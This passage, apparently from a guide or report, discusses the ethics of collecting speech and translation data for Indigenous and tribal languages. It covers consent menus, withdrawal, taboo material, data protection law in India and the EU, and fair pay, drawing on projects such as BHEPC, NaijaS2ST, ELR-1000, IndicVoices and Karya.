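*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of what Indigenous people want from such projects. The researchers surveyed 22 community leaders, teachers and language activists from the Americas, including members of Quechua, Nahua, Mixe and Zapotec communities. They recruited volunteers through public accounts, existing contacts and a call on social media. The 12 questions covered restrictions on sharing the language, the benefits and dangers of machine translation, suitable and unsuitable topics, ownership of the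 data, and who should take part. The researchers also interviewed a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist individually.

Seventeen respondents (77%) said their community placed no restriction on sharing its language with outsiders. A strong majority thought a translation system would be beneficial. Everyday talk was the most popular topic, with 15 votes, while medicine, education and culture each received 14. Asked which topics a machine should not translate, most respondents named none. Religion was the next most common answer, and people mentioned ceremonies and the sacred songs of healers. Most respondents wanted community members to take part in the research, but only one answer called for official permission.

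Opinions on ownership were much more divided. About 29% of answers favoured ownership by the community, 21% by the speakers who took part and 17% by the research group. The remaining option was public data without restrictions. These are probably shares of the options ticked rather than of the 22 respondents, because 29.4% of 22 is not a whole number. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether a team should release a poor early version of a system, so teams should tell speakers if one will appear under their language's name.

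Volunteers who answer an online survey in Spanish or English are likely to be more comfortable with technology than elderly people who speak only their own language. Mager and colleagues also stress that the answers are personal opinions and can't be generalized beyond the Americas. So the survey can't show that most Indigenous people approve of machine translation. But if 22 fairly similar people disagree this much about ownership, a team shouldn't guess what a speaker wants, and one signature covering every use of the data will hide differences in what speakers would agree to.

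Many speakers use their language to keep conversations private from outsiders, and some communities do the same in their assemblies. A good translation system removes that privacy, even if nobody recorded anything secret. The written comments also raised this risk, which consent forms rarely mention. One speaker can't prevent it by refusing if others agree, so the community has to discuss it together.

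### Explaining, checking and recording consent

The team should explain the project aloud, in the language the person uses at home. Many languages have no settled words for "dataset" or "model", so the team should work out the wording with a few speakers and test it on others before recruiting starts. The person explaining should not earn a bonus for each recruit. People need time to talk to their families, at least overnight. They should receive the same pay whichever uses they allow, because money can put pressure on them to agree.

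Kumar and colleagues show how difficult it is to obtain informed consent remotely. They report explaining the purpose and uses of the data, and the speakers' intellectual property rights over their recordings and everything derived from them, which is considerably more than BHEPC's single sentence on consent. But the pandemic prevented field visits, so the team gave all its instructions by mobile phone. Speakers unfamiliar with smartphones had trouble with a fairly simple recording app, and some of the data arrived incomplete or corrupted. These problems gave the team reason to wonder how well speakers had understood their rights over derivatives, but the ethics section does not mention checking whether they had.

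Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor way to check a speaker's understanding. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes "gratuitous concurrence", in which Indigenous people say yes to non-Indigenous people without having fully understood the question. It adds that many Indigenous people in Australia find direct questions awkward or offensive, so a quiz would not work there either. A team could instead ask the speaker to explain the project to a relative, or it could tell a short story about someone whose recording ends up on a website and invite the group to discuss what that person could do next. If the speaker's account is wrong, the team should explain the project again and wait to record.

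Where people read little, or the language is rarely written, oral consent is better than a thumbprint on a Hindi form. The team can record the explanation and the person's answers in one audio file, with the date and a witness the speaker chose. It should store this file separately from the dataset, because it contains names, and give the speaker a copy they can play.

### A menu of choices and one speaker's answers

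The menu below is a worked example for Rekha, an invented Bhili speaker from Jhabua who has recorded 200 everyday sentences and one wedding song. A Bhili speaker from the project reads out each choice, and any choice Rekha doesn't answer counts as a no.

| Choice | Rekha's answer | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Use my recordings for research on a system that writes down spoken Bhili | Yes | Trains on the 200 sentences |
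| Let a company use them in something it sells | Ask me each time | Holds them back until she agrees to a named use |
| Make a computer voice from them | No | Marks every file as barred from voice synthesis |
| Put them online for anyone to copy | Yes | Stops, and explains the conflict with her earlier answers |
| Publish my name | Only in the list of thanks | Labels the files with a code |
| Contact me about new uses | Yes, through my daughter | Notes the daughter's number |
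| Decide about the recordings after I die | My daughter | Asks the daughter whether she accepts |

Rekha agrees to put the recordings online because she wants her relatives in Gujarat to hear them. But anyone who downloads the files could make a synthetic voice from them or sell a product based on them, and the team would probably never find out. A licence could forbid these uses but not prevent them. After the team explains this, Rekha decides to let only approved applicants have the files, and the team gives her copies to send to her relatives. If the team had processed each of her answers separately, it would have published the recordings and broken its promises to her about synthetic voices and commercial use.

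Rekha can't decide alone whether the wedding song is used for training, because other women in her village sing it too. The team keeps it out of training until the women have discussed it. If they refuse, Rekha can still keep her own copy.

A year later, a company asks to use the sentences in a telephone health service. The team calls Rekha's daughter and explains the request to Rekha in Bhili. Rekha agrees to let the company train its speech recognition on the sentences. The company also wants the service to answer in a Bhili voice, but Rekha's earlier refusal of speech synthesis still applies. The company can have the sentences only if it agrees not to use them for synthesis. If the team had been unable to reach Rekha, it would have had to treat that as a refusal.

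Each restriction on a menu like this one makes the dataset harder to manage, and in a language with a handful of speakers, one refusal may remove a large share of the recordings. Asking for broad consent and relying on the team's judgement later is simpler, but speakers must then trust people who may have left the project by the time a company asks for the data. A better compromise is a shorter menu that offers only choices the team can honour. The team should store each answer with the file so that later users can see it.

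### Withdrawal before and after training

Withdrawal is easiest before training, when no model has learned from the recording and the team can simply delete it, along with its transcript and any working copies. The team can give speakers a chance to reconsider by sending each of them a copy of their recordings and waiting, perhaps for a month, before it starts training.

If someone withdraws a recording after training, the team can still delete its files, tell approved users to do the same, and leave the recording out of the next version. Consent forms should say whether and when the team will retrain the existing model after a withdrawal. The team can keep a modest promise, such as leaving the recording out of the next annual version.

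Translators who leave a job do not normally withdraw their translations, because the contract usually assigns them to the employer. The employer should state this plainly in the contract, and should still remove a former translator's name from future versions on request.

A national project in Bangladesh took more care over consent than BHEPC's statement shows, but it left the question of withdrawal until later. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes a government-funded corpus of 42 minority language varieties, with 85,792 text entries and about 107 hours of speech. The team held community meetings in eight regions before collecting data. It explained the objectives, methods and intended use, and obtained informed consent from all speakers and validators (the speakers who checked others' recordings). Members of each community then reviewed the finished dataset, and the team corrected errors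 these reviewers found.

The team put the whole corpus on a public website with no access restrictions. Each text entry has a field for the speaker's name. Rashid also plans to use the corpus for speech synthesis, but does not say whether the team told speakers about this. The right to withdraw is among the questions that "should be addressed in future phases".

Withdrawal may achieve little by then, because the platform opened in July 2025 and people may already have copied the files. The team would also need a clear list of who is entitled to withdraw. The paper reports 77 speakers in the fieldwork and 188 speaker identities in the text corpus, and its acknowledgements include 214 native speakers. These differences may have a simple explanation, but it is unclear from the consent statement which of these groups "all speakers" refers to.

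The team might have wanted to publish quickly because of languages in the corpus like Rengmitcha, which has about six remaining speakers, all over 60. The project recorded 125 minutes of their speech. This may be the last systematic recording of the language, and public access lets younger relatives listen without applying to an institution. But with so few speakers, removing names would hardly hide who is talking. The project could have let the public listen on the website and required permission to download the files or train AI models on them. Some people would still have copied the audio, but the speakers would have had a rule to cite if they objected.

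### Keeping taboo material out of the recordings

Consent forms work badly for things that a speaker didn't expect to say. In open conversation, a speaker may mention a dead relative or a secret place and notice only afterwards. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a partnership between Google and the University of Western Australia that tries to avoid recording such material at all. The project aims to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English, which about 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak.

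Two of the researchers, Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard, had previously recorded "yarning", an Indigenous form of storytelling and conversation. Those recordings, in which people talked about dispossession, trauma and death by suicide, remain closed to the public. The new recordings were for Google's use, and the team expected to release them openly, so it decided against unstructured yarning. Instead, Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned company, designed picture prompts on general topics, and participants could record at home. The team planned for Indigenous research assistants, led by Collard, who is Nyungar, to check every recording and transcript. They would erase stories of specific people and places, Indigenous knowledge, trauma or loss before the team shared anything.

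This protects the speaker and anyone they mention. But picture prompts probably produce less natural conversation than yarning does. Someone other than the speaker also decides what to delete, so a team copying this method should first offer the speaker a private copy.

Before securing funding, the team approached Aboriginal scholars to form an Indigenous Advisory Committee. The university's ethics application included letters of support from these scholars and from the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies. The university's ethics board and Google's privacy and legal teams reviewed the consent forms. The committee advised on the prompts and was to have further input on open access.

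The committee's power was limited, however. Google funded the project and set its goal, which the researchers acknowledge prevented full Indigenous control, and they describe no right for the committee to stop a release. In November 2023, Google and the university also signed a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. It commits them to "work collaboratively" on how far Australian protocols should apply, so the protections still had to be negotiated. The published account mostly describes plans, so it can't show how much material the reviewers erased or whether speakers found the process safe.

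### Recordings of the dead and old archives

Archives may hold the best recordings of a language whose fluent speakers have died. Someone a linguist recorded in 1965 may have agreed to help with a dictionary, or to nothing definite, but could not have agreed to train a language model. It would be wrong to treat that agreement as permission for AI. But banning all use of the tapes could deprive the speakers' grandchildren of their only material for learning the language.

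If the speaker has died, a team should first check the deposit forms, field notes and letters, which may record a promise to the speaker, and then find the family and the community body with authority over the material. Some Aboriginal communities restrict hearing the voices or names of the dead, so the team should ask before playing even a sample. It should also ask separately about listening, transcribing, training speech recognition and synthesising a voice. Relatives may welcome a transcript for teaching but be horrified to hear a dead grandmother say new sentences. The team should not synthesise a voice unless the speaker clearly agreed to it while alive or the family and the community both ask for it.

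If relatives disagree, the team should leave the recording out for now, because adding a recording to a later model is far easier than removing one from an existing model. If nobody can identify the speaker, the team can play or describe the recording at a community meeting, where custom allows, and wait for people to come forward. Until then, the team could give the community a copy to listen to, without using the recording for training. Returning copies first gives people something useful before the team asks for anything. One respondent to Mager and colleagues' survey was wary of academic institutions because the respondent's people still had trouble accessing recordings held by academics and libraries.

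Projects recording elderly speakers now can avoid some of this difficulty by asking them who should make decisions about the recordings after they die. This is urgent for Rengmitcha, which has about six speakers.

### What data protection law requires

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will give speakers some of these protections by law. A recording of an identifiable speaker counts as personal data, though translated news sentences are mostly not the translator's personal data. Section 6 of the act, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 6 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", to be given through a clear affirmative action, and to cover only the data necessary for a stated purpose. A blanket agreement to "future AI uses" would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

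Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be about as easy as giving consent, according to the text published by ICAI, India's institute of chartered accountants. The person who withdraws bears the consequences. The Tribune's *Govt notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* reports that the accompanying rules require a notice in plain language, with an itemised description of the data and a link for withdrawing consent. A link is not much use to a speaker without a smartphone, so a team should also accept withdrawal by phone call or in person.

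The language provision is weak for most tribal speakers. A person may ask to see the consent request in English or in any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution's Eighth Schedule. The list includes Santali but not Bhili, so a team could comply by giving a Bhili speaker a Hindi form she cannot follow, even though her consent would hardly be informed.

These duties are not yet in force. The government deferred the main ones for 18 months from November 2025 (Bar and Bench, *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*), and Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, gives the starting date as 13 May 2027. The board that is supposed to enforce the act still had no chairperson or members in mid-November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). If a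 person consented before the act takes effect, the holder of the data must send them a notice as soon as reasonably practicable (Nishith Desai Associates, *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*). The holder may keep using the data until the person withdraws consent.

Many language projects may be exempt from these duties. Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* describes broad exemptions for research and statistics, unless someone uses the results to make decisions about identifiable people. There are also exemptions for government bodies and for publicly disclosed data. A university collecting speech for research could probably rely on the research exemption, but a company training a commercial voice assistant would have a weaker claim to it. A university that plans to pass its recordings to a company should therefore obtain consent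 that meets the full legal standard from the start.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can also apply to recordings made in India if, for example, a university in Germany processes them. It treats an identifiable voice as personal data, and as specially protected biometric data if someone processes it to identify the speaker uniquely. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The organisation must also tell people who controls the data, why it wants them, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Researchers may ask for consent to an area of research when they cannot yet specify every purpose, and may refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, although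 individual countries may make their own rules.

Both laws protect individuals, not groups. The Indian act gives its rights to the "Data Principal", whom IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) defines as the individual to whom the data relates. If one of the last six speakers of a language agreed to a synthetic voice and the other five objected, neither law would give the five a say over that person's recordings. They would have a say only if the community's own agreement with the project gave them one.

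## Setting fair pay and checking it

Documentation for language datasets often describes the pay as fair without giving enough detail to check. Singh and colleagues say they paid the Bhili translators fairly, but publish no salary. Other projects publish a price per sentence or per recording, but not how long the work took. To judge whether pay was fair, a reader needs the amount paid, the hours worked and a standard to compare them with.

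### What counts as fair

The lowest standard is the legal minimum wage. In India it varies by state, occupation and skill, and it may not protect people whom a project treats as independent contributors. A living wage is higher and is the amount a full-time worker needs to support a household decently at local prices. A project could also match what agencies pay professional translators, pay more because few people have the skill, or give contributors a share of later revenue from the data.

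These standards can give very different rates, as this example with invented amounts shows. Suppose a Bhili translator lives where the minimum wage is ₹400 for an eight-hour day and a household needs ₹25,000 a month to live decently. The legal minimum is ₹50 an hour, and the living wage for a sole earner working 208 hours a month is about ₹120 an hour. A city agency pays ₹1 a word for translation between Hindi and Gujarati, so a translator who translates 300 words an hour earns ₹300 an hour.

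The same price per word would underpay Bhili translators. Sentences in BHEPC average about 22 words, and the translators' reported hours imply a pace of roughly 90 words an hour. At ₹1 a word, they would earn ₹90 an hour, less than the living wage. Singh and colleagues note that Bhili lacks glossaries and reference works, so translators presumably spent much of their time settling questions that a Gujarati translator could look up. A project that copies the market price per word doesn't pay its translators for that extra time.

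A shortage of speakers often fails to raise pay, because there may be only one buyer for work in a rare language. If a single ministry or laboratory wants Bhili translations, translators can't take their skill to a competitor, so their acceptance of a rate is weak evidence that it was fair. Tying pay strictly to scarcity is also uncomfortable, since the price would rise each time one of the last speakers died. Scarcity works better as a reason to pay extra for tasks that few people can do, such as ruling on a disputed spelling.

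The most defensible policy is to pay at least a living wage for every hour worked, professional rates for professional skill, and a share of any later income. That share can't replace wages, because many language datasets never earn anything.

### Published rates in common terms

Three other projects publish enough about pay to compare with BHEPC. *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech translation dataset in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin, low-resource languages with tens of millions of speakers each. *ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,060 recipes in ten languages of eastern India. *INDICVOICES* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) contains recordings of 16,237 speakers of India's 22 constitutionally listed languages, including Santali and Bodo.

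| Work | Published payment | Time | Hourly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BHEPC, translation | Monthly salary, no amount given | 14.7 minutes a sentence | Unknown |
| NaijaS2ST, translation | $0.50 a sentence | 14.7 minutes, if as slow as BHEPC | $2.04 |
| NaijaS2ST, translation | $0.50 a sentence | 5 minutes (assumed) | $6.00 |
| NaijaS2ST, reading aloud | $15 for 250 sentences | 3 hours (assumed) | $5.00 |
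| ELR-1000, a simple recipe | $8.68 | 2 hours (assumed) | $4.34 |
| ELR-1000, an elaborate recipe | $8.68 | 8 hours (assumed) | $1.09 |
| IndicVoices, recording session | Half the local daily wage | 1 to 4 hours | One to four times the local hourly wage |

The BHEPC figure comes from dividing 27,000 hours by 110,000 sentences. If the hours cover only the 80,000 sentences that people translated by hand, the pace was about 20 minutes a sentence.

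The reported hours also imply a very heavy workload. Ten people sharing 27,000 hours over 11 months would each have worked about 245 hours a month, or more than nine hours a day, six days a week. The total may include reviewers and post-editors who are not counted in the "average 10 professional translators". It may also be an estimate, since ten people working 300 nine-hour days would come to exactly 27,000 hours. Or the translators may have worked such long weeks, which would make their hourly pay lower than their salary suggests. A monthly salary of ₹30,000, for example, comes to ₹144 an hour over 208 hours but only ₹122 over 245. Without the salary and the actual hours, nobody can work out the hourly rate.

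The $2.04 figure for NaijaS2ST shows what Bhili translators would earn if a team paid them the Nigerian price without timing the work. It is not an estimate of what the Nigerian translators earned. They translated news sentences into languages with far more written material than Bhili, and may well have worked several times faster.

The project's translation budget is also hard to reconcile with its sentence counts. Maltais and colleagues report spending over $11,000 on translation, which would buy 22,000 sentences at $0.50 each. But their table of sources lists only 8,503 newly added sentences, which would cost about $4,250. The total might include review work or translations the team later dropped, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

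Each Hausa, Igbo or Yorùbá reader seems to have produced about an hour of finished speech for $15, based on the published hours of audio. They worked longer than that, because they also had to prepare, re-record mistakes and send files through the Telegram messaging app. Maltais and colleagues call $15 a fair rate in Nigeria and say they left contributors room to negotiate. Negotiation is a useful safeguard because contributors can ask for more when the work is harder than the team expected.

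### ELR-1000 and the flat rate per recipe

Karya, an Indian non-profit that offers paid data work on mobile phones, began the ELR-1000 project with a trial in three remote villages in Jharkhand, where about 30 Sadri-speaking women each recorded one recipe. It then worked with local NGOs to recruit one coordinator for each of ten languages, ranging from Kaman Mishmi, which Joshi and colleagues call critically endangered, to Assamese, which they call relatively resource-rich.

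Each coordinator recruited 30 to 50 people, mostly women, who were trained in person. Participants photographed the dish as they cooked and added text or spoken explanations later, so the app didn't interrupt the cooking. The app also worked offline. An average entry has about 200 words, 11 photographs and 27 recordings lasting under three minutes in total. Once the coordinator approved a recipe, Karya paid the contributor $8.68 through the app.

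Payments for recipes therefore came to about $9,200, or about $23 for each of 394 contributors. *What's Not on the Plate?* (Gogoi, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same recipes, gives the price as ₹750 but counts only 338 participants, all women, which would raise the average to about $27. Neither paper explains why the counts differ.

Neither paper reports the time per recipe either. Two hours seems a reasonable assumption for a simple dish, but some dishes involved early-morning foraging and hours of traditional preparation. At eight hours, the rate would fall to $1.09 an hour. A woman who goes into the forest because the project wants a particular dish is working for the project, so her time should count. Time spent cooking an ordinary dinner can fairly be left out, because the family would have eaten anyway.

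Joshi and colleagues write that a fixed rate "felt unfair to those doing more work", but that dismissing simple dishes would have been culturally inappropriate. They therefore required a minimum number of steps in every recipe. This kept out very thin entries, but the woman who had spent all day on an elaborate recipe still earned no more for it. A better solution would be a base payment for every recipe plus a supplement for extra hours, agreed before the cooking starts. This would pay for the extra labour without ranking one family's food above another's.

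The way Karya recruited participants also makes their agreement to the price weaker evidence that it was fair. It chose mainly women because household duties kept them at home and they had few other ways to earn money. This directed income to people who needed it, but they also had little power to refuse a low rate. Gogoi and colleagues add that many participants initially didn't believe anyone would pay for recipes and stories. People who doubt they will be paid are unlikely to bargain. A team can address this doubt by paying for a trial task on the same day and then discussing the price for the rest.

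The age range was 15 to 45. A project that hires 15-year-olds needs their agreement and a parent's, and has to check child labour law. The upper limit probably excluded some of the most experienced cooks.

### Choosing a form of payment

A monthly salary suits translators who work on a corpus for most of a year. They can spend half an hour on a difficult sentence without losing money, and have time to discuss spelling with one another. The contract should cap the hours and pay for overtime, because otherwise a team that falls behind can meet its deadline by working longer days. A cap would help prevent workloads like the 245 hours a month implied for BHEPC.

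Hourly pay is better for work of unpredictable length, such as resolving disagreements between translators. Someone has to record the hours, which can feel like surveillance if the team tracks workers through an app. A timesheet that workers fill in and keep a copy of is usually enough.

A piece rate is payment per sentence, recording or other unit. It is easy to administer, and it suits people who fit the work around children or farming. But it rewards speed over care, and workers earn less per hour when the material is difficult. A team that uses piece rates should time a varied sample of the work with several speakers, including slow ones, and set the rate so that the slower workers still earn the hourly minimum. It should also top up the pay of anyone whose batch turns out to be unusually hard.

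IndicVoices used a simple alternative for one-off recording sessions, which took between one and four hours. Javed and colleagues counted each session as half a day's work and paid half the prevailing daily wage in the speaker's district, subject to the participant's agreement. If a working day is eight hours, even a slow reader or nervous speaker who needed the full four hours earned the normal local rate.

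Basing pay on local wages has the drawback of reproducing local inequalities. A speaker in a poor district gets less than one in a rich district for a recording that is just as useful to developers, and where women earn less than men for the same labour, the team has to decide whose wage is "prevailing". A national minimum for all districts would reduce the gap between districts, and paying everyone the higher local wage would avoid the gap between women and men.

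Paying a fixed amount per person also gives the team a reason to record as much as it can in each session. Javed and colleagues set a minimum of 20 minutes of recorded speech per person, partly because a speaker who gave only four or five minutes would still be owed half a day's wage, and sessions that short would have multiplied the budget four or five times. Their choice was reasonable, but a team under similar pressure should also set a maximum session length.

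Elders who tell stories or advise on ritual vocabulary may find an hourly rate insulting. The project can instead offer an honorarium, a fixed payment that recognises their standing, and custom may call for food, cloth or another gift alongside it. The project should also pay for transport and for the relative who comes to help. It should pay the elder even if the recording proves unusable, because the elder has still given the time. An elder who checks translations every week is doing regular skilled work and should receive a wage, because calling the payment an honorarium would disguise a low salary.

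### Karya's hourly minimum and royalties

Karya is the best-known organization to make high pay a selling point in this kind of work. TIME reports that Karya's co-founder, Manu Chopra, met data workers who earned $0.40 an hour for data worth at least ten times as much. Karya pays at least $5 an hour, which TIME puts at around 20 times the Indian minimum wage. NDTV still quoted the $5 rate, about ₹455, when covering the 2026 AI summit.

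The comparison with the minimum wage uses a low baseline. One-twentieth of ₹455 is about ₹23 an hour, or ₹182 for an eight-hour day, and many Indian states set higher minimums. Still, $5 an hour is well above the living wage in the Bhili example. It is also far more than the pay in the speech-data job that Karya describes in an account of the industry, in which an Indian worker earns less than $2 a shift and spends most of it on food and a 40-mile commute.

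Karya's own documents are less definite about the minimum. In its application to MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises, Karya says it pays 20 times the local minimum wage "on average", so many people could earn less. Its main website gives no hourly rate. The ELR-1000 payment allows a partial check. At the advertised minimum of $5 an hour, $8.68 covers about an hour and three-quarters, so any recipe that took longer paid less than the minimum, unless Karya left cooking time out of its calculation.

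The hourly rate is also a poor guide to how much people earn over a year. Karya reports that by July 2026 it had distributed $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers. That is about $22 each, or less than five hours' work at $5 an hour. Some of those people may never have done a task, so the typical active worker probably earned more. But Karya attributes the success of its top 1% of earners to continuous access to work rather than education. A few hours at a high rate provide welcome extra income, but not enough to live on.

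Karya also reports that it raised workers' annual income by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, compared with the earlier income workers reported in surveys. This figure is hard to interpret because 72% of workers had no income of their own before Karya, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. According to the MIT Solve application, the average prior income in the communities Karya serves was $156 a year, so a 25.8% rise would be about $40.

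Karya reports a more useful figure on its impact page: 81% of its revenue from data contracts in the last fiscal year went to workers as wages. An auditor could check this against the accounts, and few projects publish anything similar. However, the figure doesn't show what anyone earned per hour.

There is little independent evidence on earnings. Karya cites a randomised trial of 1,670 households in West Bengal, connected with the poverty research centre J-PAL, in which flexible work from home tripled women's take-up of jobs. The trial is good evidence that many women want such work, but it doesn't test what Karya pays them. Press reports repeat the $5 figure, but this is no substitute for checking payment records. Ethical branding in this industry calls for caution. TIME found that some Kenyan workers for Sama, an outsourcing company that also marketed itself as ethical, earned less than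 $2 an hour and said that the material they handled had traumatised them.

In 2024 Fairwork, a research project that rates gig-work platforms, found that only 2 of 11 Indian platforms ensured that workers earned at least the local minimum wage. The platforms included BigBasket, which delivers groceries, and Urban Company, which provides home services, so the result doesn't transfer directly to language work. But Fairwork looks at earnings after expenses, which is worth copying. For a speaker recording at home, expenses include mobile data, electricity and wear on the phone. A project can check its pay by asking a sample of workers to log all their time for a week, including training, waiting and repeats. It can then publish the median and the lowest hourly earnings, since an average would hide the workers who earn too little.

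Karya also promises royalties, but it is inconsistent about what triggers them. The impact page says that workers own their data and earn royalties "whenever it is used". In Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage*, a Karya representative describes payment each time the data is resold. If Karya built a Marathi dataset for Microsoft and later sold it to Google, the contributors would receive more money. These commitments are very different because a company may buy a dataset once and use it thousands of times.

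Karya publishes no total for royalties paid, so it is unclear how much workers have received. Openly released data may earn no royalties. Karya says 48,000 workers helped create the speech dataset for Project Vaani, which is now open source, and a company that can download the data for free has no reason to buy it. Even a sale may bring each person little. If a company paid $10,000 for ELR-1000 and contributors received 20%, they would earn $1.89 per recipe.

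Royalties are still worth including, because a dataset occasionally becomes valuable and its contributors should share the income when it does. The contract needs to state what triggers payment, the percentage, who will keep contributors' contact details up to date, and who receives the money after a contributor dies. If the team intends to release the data for free, it should tell contributors that royalties are unlikely and set the initial payment accordingly.

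### Authorship, credit and training

Crediting contributors by name costs a project little money, and a translator who can point to a published dataset may find it easier to get the next job. IndicVoices credits its staff unusually well. Its paper names translators and transcribers by language and role, including 14 people on the Santali translation team, and a few of the translators are also authors. The BHEPC paper doesn't name its translators, and its four authors are all from the Delhi institute.

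Authorship is appropriate for people who supplied sentences and also shaped the dataset, such as the native speakers who compiled BHEPC's spelling lexicon. A co-author can object to a misleading description before publication, which someone in the acknowledgements usually can't. The team should explain in the contributor's own language what authorship involves, and pay for time spent reading and correcting drafts. Some people will prefer to be named only in the acknowledgements, or not at all, particularly if they recorded something personal.

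Training can help people move into better-paid work, and Karya offers mobile courses for this. But learning to use a project's own app mainly benefits the project, so the team should pay for those hours at the normal rate. Contributors can't buy food with a certificate or a place on the author list, so neither can justify a lower wage.

### A budget for 20,000 sentences

A team planning a smaller Bhili corpus could base a first budget on BHEPC's pace and Karya's advertised minimum of $5 an hour. The budget below assumes 10 translators and 2 reviewers. The times for review, resolving disagreements and training are also assumptions, which the team should replace with times measured in a pilot.

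| Item | Basis | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 14.7 minutes a sentence | 4,900 | $24,500 |
| Review by a second speaker | 5 minutes a sentence | 1,667 | $8,333 |
| Resolving disagreements | 2,000 sentences, two people for 10 minutes each | 667 | $3,333 |
| Training and spelling meetings | 12 people for 40 hours | 480 | $2,400 |
| Phones, data and travel | 10% of wages | | $3,857 |
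| Reserve for difficult material | 10% of wages | | $3,857 |
| **Total** | | **7,713** | **$46,280** |

This comes to about $2.31 a sentence. At NaijaS2ST's price of $0.50, the team would have budgeted $10,000 for translation and might have left out the other costs. The $2.31 doesn't include salaries for coordinators and engineers, honoraria for elders, or any payment to the community as a whole.

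The total depends heavily on how fast the translators work. If they needed only five minutes a sentence, it would fall to $26,880. A team should therefore pay several translators to work through a few hundred varied sentences, and time them, before it applies for funding. If the grant is too small, the team should collect fewer sentences, because cutting the pay rate or dropping the review to keep the planned number would hurt the translators or the quality of the data.

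### Unpaid, late and rejected work

Many speakers would gladly work on their language for nothing, and some communities run their own dictionary and recording projects with volunteers only. Payment can harm such a project if it makes people compete for the work instead of sharing it. That is a good reason to let a community choose to volunteer on something it controls, but a poor reason for an outside team with salaried engineers to leave speakers unpaid, especially if a company will use the results. Unpaid work also favours people who can afford to work unpaid, so the data may under-represent poorer speakers. Maltais and colleagues decided against relying on volunteer recordings because of the scale of the work, and any project that needs 250 sentences from each person should probably do the same.

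Late payment can do as much harm as a low rate. Someone who has bought mobile data to upload recordings may need the money that week, and may not have the confidence to chase a university's finance office. The team should have the money for wages before work starts, set a payment date and give contributors the phone number of someone who can fix payment problems. It should also ask each person how they want to be paid, since a payment into a husband's bank account may never reach the woman who earned it.

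Rejected work is harder to deal with, because a team needs some protection against careless or dishonest contributions and can reasonably refuse to pay for proven fraud. In IndicVoices, reviewers found individuals posing as several participants and groups of people recording under one identity. Some of the false ages and genders in the records also looked deliberate, perhaps to meet the project's diversity quotas.

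Most rejected recordings are not fraudulent, however. The most common problems in NaijaS2ST were background noise, poor microphones and low volume, which depend more on a speaker's home and phone than on effort. Quality checks removed about 24% of the recorded training hours in Nigerian Pidgin but only 3% in Yorùbá. If pay had depended on acceptance, Pidgin speakers would have lost a far larger share of their earnings than Yorùbá speakers. The paper doesn't say whether the team paid for rejected recordings. In IndicVoices, rejection rates were highest for languages where the team ran several pilots before it found suitable local partners, so recordings were sometimes rejected because of how the project was organised.

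A team should pay for honest attempts and bear the cost of rejected recordings itself. It can limit that cost by checking the first few recordings immediately, as IndicVoices' coordinators did while sitting with each speaker. In ELR-1000, the local coordinator had to approve work before contributors were paid, which gave one person a lot of power over neighbours' earnings. Contributors in such a system need each rejection explained in their own language, a paid chance to correct the work, and a right to appeal to someone other than the coordinator.

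### Whether high pay distorts consent

Research ethics committees sometimes worry that a large payment will persuade people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. A woman with no income of her own might record a private family story for $8.68, or say that she understands voice synthesis when she doesn't. Paying less does not remove this problem, because people in urgent need may also accept a small payment and face the same risk for less money.

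Whether good pay undermines consent depends on the task. Translating a school textbook is a job, and good pay doesn't invalidate a translator's decision to take it, just as a good salary doesn't invalidate a teacher's decision to work. For personal stories or songs, the team should pay for the speaker's time and keep that payment separate from permission to use the recording. The speaker receives the full amount at the end of the session, decides about release later, and keeps the money even after refusing or withdrawing permission.

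High pay can also cause trouble within a community. If a coordinator hires mainly relatives, other families may resent the project. A rate far above local wages could draw teachers away from their classes, and people may feel unable to criticise a project that supports their neighbours. A team can reduce these problems by advertising the work openly, sharing it among families and agreeing the rate with the local assembly. But the assembly should not be able to push the rate below the living wage, because its members may not be the people doing the work.

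## Producing and checking the data with the community

Once speakers have agreed to take part and know what they will earn, someone has to choose what they translate or talk about, decide how words are spelled, judge the results and remove anything that should stay within the community. It matters who makes these decisions because they shape the language a model later produces. A team can hire many speakers and still make all the decisions itself.

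### Translating set text or recording free speech

The quickest way to build a parallel corpus is to translate existing sentences from a dominant language. Each translation is paired with its source sentence, the team can plan the mix of topics, and text that is already public contains few private details. BHEPC, the Bhili corpus, started from Hindi news, government text and textbooks.

But the source text limits what a model can do. Singh and colleagues trained one version of a model only on government text and tested it on translating Bhili into Hindi. On a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, it scored 60 for government text and 33 for school textbooks. They didn't test household conversation, where the score could be even lower. They also set a minimum sentence length, which excluded phrases such as "Thank you" and "Yes, sir" that they considered repetitive or uninformative.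 Excluding short phrases is reasonable for official documents, but people often use them when talking to a nurse.

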